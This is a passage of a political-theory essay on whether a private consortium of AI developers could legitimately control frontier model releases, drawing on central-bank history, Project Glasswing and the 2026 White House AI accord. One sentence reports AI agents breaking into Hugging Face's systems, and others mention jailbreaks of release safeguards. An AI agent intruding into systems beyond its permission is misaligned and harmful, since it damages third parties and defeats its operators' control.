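Majone and Moravcsik both assume that insulated officials are good at their work. Many theorists of legitimacy accept this but deny that competence entitles anyone to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. A doctor may know better than her patient whether an operation is wise, but she still needs the patient's consent to operate.

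*Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Fjørtoft 2023) sets out three conditions for a claim to rule by competence: a common good that nobody seriously contests, experts who know how to achieve it, and judgments free of political values. Fjørtoft concentrates on the third. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists assessing a chemical may overlook a carcinogen or condemn a harmless product. Drug regulators face the same trade-off. Choosing a threshold of proof means deciding which error is worse, and no data can settle that.

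The same holds for a release. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model that turns out to be safe, H the harm of releasing one that turns out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Releasing is better than withholding if (1 − p)B > pH, which means

p < B / (B + H).

Someone who considers the harm nine times as large as the benefit will release a model at any risk below 10%, while someone who considers it 99 times as large will release only below 1%. If tests put the risk at 5%, they will disagree even though they accept the same evidence. They might agree if further tests moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%, but they cannot learn from testing how to weigh a hospital's loss against a programmer's convenience.

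Fjørtoft concludes that an institution needs more democratic input when uncertainty is greater and the consequences of error are worse. This leaves room for technical bodies where little is at stake or the evidence is strong. Frontier AI releases involve both high uncertainty and severe consequences of error. A defender of Majone could accept this and propose that a legislature set the acceptable risk, as the British government sets the inflation target, while experts estimate the probability of harm. That would be an improvement, although the estimate itself involves judgment when the danger is new.

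The political scientist Kathleen McNamara doubted that competence explains why governments delegate. In *Rational Fictions* (2002), she argued that central bank independence spread more because it looked legitimate than because it worked. Governments in difficulty copied an arrangement that respected countries and investors regarded as proper. She was challenging Majone's premise that independent bodies provide needed credibility, and the inflation record is too ambiguous to refute her. Majone could reply that an arrangement may be justified even if governments adopted it for appearance's sake. Her argument suggests some caution about imitating such bodies for AI. The public might accept a consortium with a scientific board and recorded votes because it looked like a drug regulator, before it had made any good decisions.

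### Tucker's tests and powers taken back

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to say in *Unelected Power* (2018) which tasks a democracy may give to an independent agency. In his view it should do so only if:

- the legislature can specify the goal clearly enough to monitor progress towards it;
- society's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable, and failure would carry a major social cost;
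- the government has a genuine problem in committing itself to the policy;
- the agency's instruments are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or materially shift political power;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency, and society can offer its leaders enough esteem to keep them to their task.

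An AI release gatekeeper would pass some of these tests. There is a real commitment problem, failure could do very great harm, and there are capable evaluators outside the companies. But nobody has a measurable goal for the gatekeeper, and public preferences about such a new technology are very unlikely to be stable. Whether it passes the test on distribution and values depends on which parts of the decision it is given. Tucker's word "big" is also open to interpretation, since he accepts independent central banks even though raising interest rates moves money from borrowers to savers. His line is best understood as a point on Follesdal and Hix's continuum.

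Delegation is easier to accept if voters' representatives can reverse it. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2023) examines whether they do, through studies of courts, central banks, regulators and international bodies in Europe, Africa and Latin America. Some governments have taken powers back. Several in Europe returned decisions about prices from independent regulators to ministries, to protect established firms or avoid unpopular increases, and some in Latin America instructed central banks to finance government deficits. Majone and the inflation economists worried about these temptations.

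Such reversals have been limited, even though Thatcher and colleagues chose institutions that had come under strong political attack, where reversals seemed most likely. None of the five largest European countries abolished an independent regulator, and governments often dropped plans to remove powers, removed them only temporarily or later restored them. Many agencies gained powers. Politicians who wanted to restrain an institution often used means they already had, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. So the democratic check exists but is weak in practice. A consortium would be even less subject to it, because the public never gave it a power that a government could take back.

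### Four questions inside one release

A yes-or-no decision on releasing a model involves at least four questions, which belong at different points on the continuum.

| Question | Kind of decision | What it takes to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit unknown software flaws? | Technical | Tests that outsiders can check |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Value judgment | A choice about which error is worse |
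| Who gets access first? | Distribution | A rule for ranking competing claims |
| Should every developer slow down? | Economic and foreign policy | A political decision, probably in several countries |

Anthropic's evidence about Claude Mythos Preview shows that a private company can answer the technical question convincingly, and that it needs no public authority to do so when others can verify the facts it reports. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers patched both, so outsiders could confirm that the flaws were real. For many unpatched flaws, the company published cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of documents it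 would reveal later, so that anyone could then check that it had not changed them.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June was about how much risk is acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect attacks quickly. The government issued its directive because of a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases.

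Anthropic asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" through which the government could block unsafe releases. Tests can measure how often attacks succeed, but someone with public authority has to decide what rate is acceptable. Both sides could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about that standard.

Whether to slow down is the question experts are least able to settle. A slower pace would give workers and regulators time to adapt, delay medical research that depends on better models, and perhaps let foreign rivals catch up. People who agree on these effects can still disagree about whether to slow down. Anthropic wrote in the Glasswing announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A company may hold that opinion, but a consortium that set a common pace would be acting on a foreign policy opinion on everyone's behalf.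 The Trump administration had also made winning the race with China a priority, so a consortium that slowed down would be overriding a choice an elected government had already made.

These questions are hard to separate in practice, as Majone warned about scientists who assess risks for politicians. A gatekeeper can reduce the problem by publishing its test results separately from its recommendation, so that others can reach a different verdict from the same evidence. But if a model is withheld from the public, someone must then decide who may have it, and in April 2026 no public body was ready to make that decision.

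### Project Glasswing and the order of protection

Anthropic alone decided who would get access to Mythos Preview. On April 7 it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to search for flaws in their own and open-source systems and share what they learned as far as they could.

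The security case for limiting the release is that defenders need a head start. The same ability helps attackers and defenders, but a defender has to verify a flaw, tell the maintainer, and write and install a patch, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A general release would have given both sides the model at the same time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If maintainers could fix 500 flaws a week, they would clear 10,000 in 20 weeks, before the first 6 months were up. At 200 a week they would need 50 weeks, and attackers might have a similar model for about half that time.

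Restricted access also protected many people who never received the model. When Apple fixes a phone's operating system or volunteers fix Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits. For shared software, Glasswing came close to a Pareto improvement. It did much less for systems that only one organisation uses. If JPMorganChase finds and fixes a flaw in its own payment software, its customers are safer, but this does nothing for the customers of a bank in Frankfurt that cannot run the same search, and that bank may become a more attractive target.

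The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank publicly urged the EU in late April to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, because banks could not realistically test their defences without it. The Swiss financial regulator worried instead about the dangers of broad access. Access also depended on which company owned a model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI offered the European Commission its own new model. Anthropic, by contrast, had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join Glasswing, nearly two months after the launch.

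The objection to this holds even if Anthropic chose well. Singh complained in ProMarket that nobody outside the company knew how it had decided which firms counted as critical. Meta and Oracle, for example, were missing. (Singh calls the partners a consortium, but they had no joint control over the release.) In June Anthropic explained the next round more fully. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

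That is a sensible criterion, but it is not the only one. Counting the people affected favours large technology suppliers over a small country's power grid, even though a grid failure might be far worse for each person affected. Putting hospitals first would produce a different list, as would favouring organisations too poor to hire security experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public authorities, rather than vaccine makers, decided whether nurses or the elderly within a country should be vaccinated first, and voters could blame them for the decision.

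Anthropic's best defence is that someone had to choose at once. A person at a fire may decide whom to pull out first without a mandate, and waiting for a legislature in April would have left the flaws unpatched. This justifies the first selection better than the later ones, because with each month the company had more time to publish criteria or hand the choice to someone else. The restriction also didn't fully protect against misuse, since Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

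The US government soon took part in the selection, but this did not settle who was entitled to choose. In April the White House opposed adding about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied the shortage and said it was still discussing new partners with the government. In late June the Commerce Department decided who got Mythos 5 back first, approving what Anthropic described to Fortune (2026) as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

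Elected officials have a democratic mandate that Anthropic lacks. But they acted through an informal objection and an export licence, and Congress had set no criteria for choosing whom to protect. They also answer only to American voters, so the bank in Frankfurt had no more say in the US government's list than in Anthropic's.

In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together the private and public sectors might be ideal for running this work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic was still running the scheme itself. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. This is fairer than having the company select teams itself, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

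## What a statutory mandate provides

Anthropic could choose whom to protect with Claude Mythos Preview because it owned the model and no law governed the choice. Central banks and drug regulators act under a statutory mandate, a law that gives a body its power, defines its task and limits, and can be amended or repealed. A mandate has six separate functions, and a consortium could replace some of them much more easily than others.

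### Six functions and a clause for each

Five of the functions each have a clause in the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress passed in 1913 and has often amended. The clause on judicial review comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal agencies in general. "The Board" means the Board of Governors, which runs the US central bank.

| Function | Clause |
|---|---|
| Transfers authority from those who hold it | Banks must keep reserves "as the Board may prescribe by regulation" |
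| Names the task | The central bank must promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" |
| Sets limits | The Board may normally require reserves of no more than 14% of checking deposits, and only to carry out monetary policy |
| Binds people who did not consent | The duty falls on "each depository institution", including banks that never joined the Federal Reserve System |
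| Gives courts a standard for review | Judges must set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations" |
| Lets the legislature amend or end the arrangement | "The right to amend, alter, or repeal this Act is hereby expressly reserved" |

The rule on reserves once worked much as a consortium's rules would. Until 1980, the Board could require only members of the Federal Reserve System to hold reserves, which is money a bank has to keep idle, and state-chartered banks were free to resign. Reserves earned no interest, so membership became expensive when interest rates rose in the 1970s. If a bank had to hold $120 million in reserves and could have lent the money at 10%, membership cost it up to $12 million a year. Hundreds of banks left. In 1980 Congress extended the requirement to every institution that takes checking deposits, whether or not it was a member.

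Those banks did nothing dishonest by resigning when restraint became costly, since they were allowed to leave. Only Congress could solve the problem, because the remaining members could not impose the rule on banks that had resigned. An AI developer with a finished model would also find restraint costly and be free to leave.

The provisions on courts and amendment matter when a body goes beyond its task. In 1984 the Board tried to regulate firms that offered nearly the same services as banks but avoided the legal definition of one. The law defined a bank as an institution that made commercial loans and took deposits that customers had a legal right to withdraw on demand. The Board's new rule also covered accounts that customers could withdraw on demand in practice. The Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986). The judges had to decide only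 whether the rule fitted the definition, not whether it was good for banking. They left any change to Congress, which rewrote the definition the following year.

### How much a contract can replace

A consortium's members could write a charter that defines its task and limits, perhaps more precisely than the Federal Reserve's mandate does. For example, they could agree to review only models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to decide within 30 days. A court would normally enforce such terms among the members. But they could vote to widen the task a week later, and no outsider could stop them.

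Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's zone of discretion as the powers it has received minus the means its principals have to shape or annul its decisions. For the Board's power over reserves, those means are the 14% ceiling, court review and Congress's right to repeal the law. A consortium's charter would give the public no such means. Some public bodies also have a very wide zone of discretion. For example, governments can reverse the European Court of Justice's readings of the EU's treaties only by changing the treaties. But those governments signed the treaties, whereas the public has no agreement with a consortium.

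The transfer of authority is harder for private bodies to imitate. In the standard account of parliamentary democracy, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe it, voters authorise legislators, ministers draw their powers from parliament, and a statute determines how much discretion an official has. Nobody in that chain gave developers power over AI releases. Property law entitles each company to control its own model, and a defender could argue that the state granted the power indirectly this way, but this entitlement does not authorise six companies to decide whether a seventh may release its model.

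A contract also cannot bind the seventh company or a developer in China, and it gives outsiders who object to a decision little basis to sue. A hospital that wanted to use a blocked model would not be a party to the agreement, so it could not ask a judge whether the members had followed their own charter. Contract law would let the members give outsiders that right, but they could usually remove it before anyone had relied on it.

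If Congress repealed the Federal Reserve Act, authority over the currency would return to Congress. Congress could also outlaw a consortium of AI developers, but it could not take back the consortium's power over releases, because it never granted that power. Those decisions would return to the individual developers, which would still own their models, and the public would gain no say over releases.

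### A company's right to withhold its own product

A defender of the consortium can object that none of this matters, since nobody needs a mandate to refrain from selling something. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". It would be strange to call such restraint a usurpation of public power. US law broadly supports this view, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) that a manufacturer may generally decide for itself whom to deal with.

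The objection is sound for one company, or for six that independently reach the same decision, but it becomes weaker once they agree to restrain one another. A member that believes its model is safe would then have to withhold it if its rivals voted no. The member accepted that rule when it joined, but its customers did not. A hospital can buy a similar model elsewhere if one developer withholds its own, but not if all of them have agreed to do so.

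Such agreements can violate antitrust law even when their purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. A joint rule about dangerous AI models might do better in court, since the developers would still compete on price and quality, and courts often allow reasonable technical standards. But the developers could not be sure of this in advance, and a judge would not enforce the agreement if it turned out to be unlawful.

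The right to withhold one's own product is even narrower when a refusal shuts out third parties. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. It claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. A consortium could gain the same kind of power if its members included companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing capacity, and those companies agreed not to serve any developer whose model the group had rejected. Even a start-up that had never joined would need the group's permission to operate, so the members would together be running a licensing system, although each withheld only its own products.

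### Consent, acceptance, endorsement and emergency

Consent is the best substitute for a mandate where it applies. A company that signed the agreement cannot reasonably complain when the agreement costs it money, so consent can justify votes, inspections and forfeited deposits among the members. Consent justifies less when a company cannot survive outside the group. A start-up that joins because it could not otherwise rent computing power has agreed, but without a workable alternative.

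Public acceptance covers more people but authorises less. If most people thought a consortium was doing useful work, the government would have a reason to leave it alone for now, but that would not show what people had accepted. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not agreed that six companies should set the pace. Acceptance also has no fixed term, and people who change their minds have no procedure for withdrawing it.

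Official endorsement adds a politician's judgement to the companies' own. President Trump said the AI accord he signed in September was "almost like a constitution", and added that he had signed it as president, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. An endorsement can show the public that the government does not object, and it makes prosecution less likely while that government is in office. It does not change the law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for getting it.

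Congress has since created such a procedure for national defence, in section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies that coordinate under an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, officials must attend the meetings, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it. Makers of medical supplies coordinated in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike a presidential signature, this procedure has conditions that Congress wrote beforehand.

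An emergency can justify acting without any of these, but only briefly. The law on reserves also shows how a legislature can keep an emergency power temporary. The Board may exceed the usual limits if at least five of its members find that extraordinary circumstances require it. It must consult the relevant committees of Congress and report its reasons, and the measure lapses after 180 days unless five members vote to extend it. A consortium could copy the expiry date and the duty to explain, but it would still decide for itself whether there was an emergency and whether it was over.

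### The White House accord as a test

The closest thing to a substitute mandate in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump signed it on September 29 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. It combined the companies' consent with official endorsement. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg developed the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Huang gathered support for it, and officials helped shape the wording. In Thatcher and Stone Sweet's theory, the principals write the agent's terms, but here the companies wrote most of their own terms and the president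 approved them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. Each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
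- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of the accord's four commitments is to decide jointly on releases. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the commitments lets one company inspect or stop another. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which is the part of the accord most likely to grow into a consortium.

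Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that ignores a promise made in public beside the president will lose some trust, and its own staff may object. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for breaking it. General law could cover part of the gap, since a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be liable for deceiving its customers or investors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which is responsible for policing deceptive claims.

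The accord also does not bind companies that have not signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The government body that oversees the accord, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The body has adopted a charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, but a charter cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted. A later president could disband the body without asking Congress.

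The task force has nevertheless got the companies to commit to dates, which the original accord lacked. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that each company would form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company should also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet reported any findings.

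Opinions of the accord depend on what people expect to follow it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with open questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

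The optimists have some historical support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older ways of checking power, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision also began by agreement before statute made it binding. The finding deserves some caution, because people remember the voluntary rules that grew into institutions and forget those that came to nothing. The paper itself treats publication as a first step, to be followed by a contract and then a law. It also offers a useful test. To be more than a statement of support, a commitment should include a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. The December announcement included dates but none of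 the other three elements.

### Majone's conditions in current practice

Majone's conditions for holding an independent body to account can also serve as a checklist for how companies and the federal government handle releases now.

| Condition | A developer's own decision | The federal review |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, limited objectives in law | Each company writes its own release standard | An executive order covers cyber capability; Congress has set no objective |
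| Reasons for decisions | State laws require some disclosure, but explaining a release decision is mostly voluntary | The White House had not published its criteria by September |
| Known procedures and public participation | Companies run occasional consultations on their own terms | Officials previewed the framework to selected companies |
| Review by courts | Possible after harm, difficult before it | A lawsuit seeks the framework and its legal basis |
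| Supervision by elected politicians, who can overrule openly | A task force without statutory authority meets the companies | The president controls the officials, but Congress has set no terms |
| Professional standards | Outside evaluators can warn and publish, but not stop a release | The tests are classified, so few outside experts can check them |

Neither column comes close to satisfying Majone. Developers do best on professional standards, because outside evaluators can criticise their decisions.

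### Evaluators with access but no veto

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access are harder to mislead than those who test only the finished model.

Even with access, an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A warning also does the public little good if the company decides what the evaluators may publish. Some redactions are reasonable, since a full report could help a rival copy a dangerous capability, but the company also has an interest in hiding what embarrasses it.

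Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for this, as part of a record that a company would keep of every consequential decision. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary of who was responsible for each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Anyone who withheld something from the summary would have to give a reason and a time limit, and could not hide that the record existed. Readers would know that something was missing and why, but they would depend on the supervisor to judge whether the reason was good.

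Banking has a stronger version of the same arrangement. Supervisors station examiners inside large banks. The examiners' reports are confidential, but in the US the supervisor owns them, and the bank may not publish them without permission. If the examiners find something dangerous, the supervisor can order the bank to stop, whereas an AI company can go ahead with a release even if an evaluator inside the company warns that it would be a mistake.

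### A federal review with unpublished rules

Having a government in charge does not guarantee accountability either. Officials completed the voluntary review framework that the June executive order had called for by August 1, then previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left, groups that agree on little else in technology policy. They objected partly on competition grounds, because a large company that has read the rules can prepare its next model to pass, while a small one has to guess what the rules require.

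Officials could publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and what kinds of danger count, while keeping the test questions secret. There is a fair argument for that secrecy, because publishing exactly which attacks they test for would show an adversary which ones they don't. Drug companies know the FDA's standard of evidence before they start a trial, and this does not help them fake one. Without published criteria, a developer that officials treat harshly cannot show that they treated a rival better.

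The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it. Courts have long read the Act as barring agencies from applying secret rules to the public. The government might answer that parts of the framework are classified, or that a voluntary scheme is not a rule. The suit is possible only because Congress gave people a right to federal records. The Act does not apply to private companies, so nobody could sue under it to see how a consortium voted unless a federal agency had obtained the documents.

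### Letting the public contest a decision

People affected by a decision could have some influence over it even without a vote. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public should be able to challenge AI companies' decisions, not merely be consulted about them. Several companies have tried consultation. Anthropic, for instance, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor think such exercises can be useful, but the company chooses the participants, sets the questions and decides which answers are feasible. Majority votes can also miss a danger to a small group. The many users who have never needed a particular feature of a model would probably outvote a blind user who depends on it.

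Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for effective challenges. People need the means to organise, because individuals rarely have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a company. The people who made a decision must not also judge complaints about it. And critics need information from sources the company does not control. Outside evaluators could help meet the last condition, as long as the company does not decide what they may publish.

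People can already sue an AI company over conduct that a legislature has made unlawful. OpenAI faces a class action after its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. No comparable law helps a hospital that thinks it should have received a model sooner, or a town that thinks a release has exposed its water system to an attack that has not yet happened.

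For such cases, a consortium could publish each proposed decision with a summary of the evidence, give organised groups such as hospitals or consumer associations 30 days to object, and have a panel from outside the companies answer the objections in writing. Objectors would sometimes need to see evidence that would also help attackers. British courts deal with a similar problem in national security cases by appointing security-cleared lawyers, who see the secret material on behalf of a person who is not allowed to. Rivals could use objections to delay a competitor, and 30 days is a long time when defenders urgently need a model. An emergency exception would reduce the delay, provided the panel decided when it applied. The members would also have to accept panel rulings that went against them, and because the rules would rest on a contract, the members could agree among themselves to change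 them.

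## Private ownership and independence from government

A consortium would belong to the companies whose models it judged. This would not necessarily disqualify it, since several leading central banks once had private owners, and one of the founders of American central banking thought private control made a bank more trustworthy.

### Hamilton's case for private direction

Chief Justice John Roberts recounts the early history in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Reserve's independence. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1781 it turned to a new Bank of North America, which the government and private investors owned together. The bank's directors answered only to the private stockholders.

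When Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed a national bank in 1790, he wanted it to be under "a private not a public Direction". He argued that a government short of money would be tempted to use the bank to get through an emergency. Even if the government resisted, the suspicion that politicians controlled the bank would damage its credit, especially in a crisis. Hamilton also expected the owners to be careful because their own money was at stake.

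A defender of the consortium could adapt this argument. A government gatekeeper might approve a risky model because the armed forces wanted it, or delay one from a company that had criticised the president. Company representatives do not have to win elections. But Hamilton also relied on the owners' interest matching the public's. A bank that issued too many notes would ruin its own stockholders, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no part of the developer.

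### A charter that could lapse

In 1791 Congress granted the First Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter, with privileges that its stockholders could not have given it by agreeing among themselves. The charter barred the bank from charging more than 6% interest on its loans and, unless a law allowed it, from lending the federal government more than $100,000. The Treasury secretary could demand a statement of the bank's finances as often as once a week. In 1811 Congress let the charter expire, after supporters of renewal lost by a single vote in each chamber.

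Financial trouble after the War of 1812 changed many minds, and Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816. This time the president appointed five of the 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20. In 1832 Congress voted to extend the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He easily won re-election that year.

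Roberts thinks this was a serious mistake, and partly blames it for the financial panics of the next 75 years. Even if he is right, the episode supports the banks' legitimacy, because elected politicians could end the arrangement and voters could then judge them for it. A consortium has no charter, so a legislature could not end it in the same way.

The Bank of England had private stockholders from its foundation in 1694 until 1946, under charters that Parliament granted and renewed. Even so, in 1797, after the bank had lent heavily for the war with France, the government ordered it to stop paying out gold for its notes. The law that let the bank set interest rates independently took effect in 1998, half a century after the state bought the bank. Britain's experience suggests that private ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence from government.

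### Owning, governing and profiting

The word "private" can refer to who owns a body, who governs it, or who profits from it. In today's Federal Reserve these are largely separate. Commercial banks own the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, but they cannot sell their shares. The law caps their annual dividend at 6% of their paid-in stock, however much the Federal Reserve earns. Most of the remaining profit normally goes to the Treasury.

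The owners have some influence over policy. Presidents of the regional banks hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates. But since 2010 the directors who represent commercial banks have had no part in choosing those presidents, and the Board of Governors must approve the choice. The US president appoints the seven governors with the Senate's consent, and they hold the other seven votes.

| Body | Who owns it | Who chooses its leaders | Who profits | Who can end it |
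|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Bank, 1791–1811 | Mostly private investors | Stockholders | Stockholders | Congress |
| Second Bank, 1816–1836 | Mostly private investors | Stockholders chose 20 directors, the president 5 | Stockholders | Congress |
| Regional Federal Reserve Bank | Commercial banks | Its directors, with the Board's approval | Mainly the Treasury | Congress |
| Board of Governors | The public | The president and Senate | Nobody | Congress |
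| Consortium | AI developers | AI developers | AI developers, from selling their models | AI developers |

Switzerland also separates ownership of its central bank from control of it. Anyone can buy shares in the bank on the stock exchange, but the law caps the dividend and the federal government appoints the people who set interest rates.

These examples show that private ownership alone does not rule out a public role. The consortium poses a difficulty because the same companies would own it, run it and profit from the products it approved. They could choose to give up some of these roles, for instance by letting outsiders govern it. The Federal Reserve's member banks had no such choice, because Congress set the terms of their ownership.

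Hamilton wanted to keep politicians out of the bank. A consortium would keep them out entirely, but it would not be independent of the companies it was supposed to restrain.

### The president's power to dismiss

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about how far Congress may protect the heads of public agencies from dismissal by the president. The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. The law gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This for-cause removal protection allows dismissal for misconduct but not for disagreement over policy.

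By statute, the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the limit on removal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but it overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

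Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officials who use it are acting for the president, who must be able to dismiss them. He thought the First Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments. By this reasoning, an agency that makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in the government's name is using executive power, whatever Congress calls it.

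Roberts's democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. If the president can't dismiss the commissioner either, nobody the voters elected is clearly responsible for what the agency does. Roberts also denied that such agencies were ever above politics, because an official who is safe from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress.

This is a serious challenge to Majone, who also wanted voters to know whom to blame. His solution was to let ministers overrule an agency openly, case by case, while its head stayed in office. Roberts gives a good reason for letting an elected official intervene, but a weaker one for doing it through the threat of dismissal. A president can use that threat in private, before an agency has decided anything. Voters also have only one vote every four years on everything a president does, so they cannot use it to reject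 a single merger decision, and a president in a second term will not face them again.

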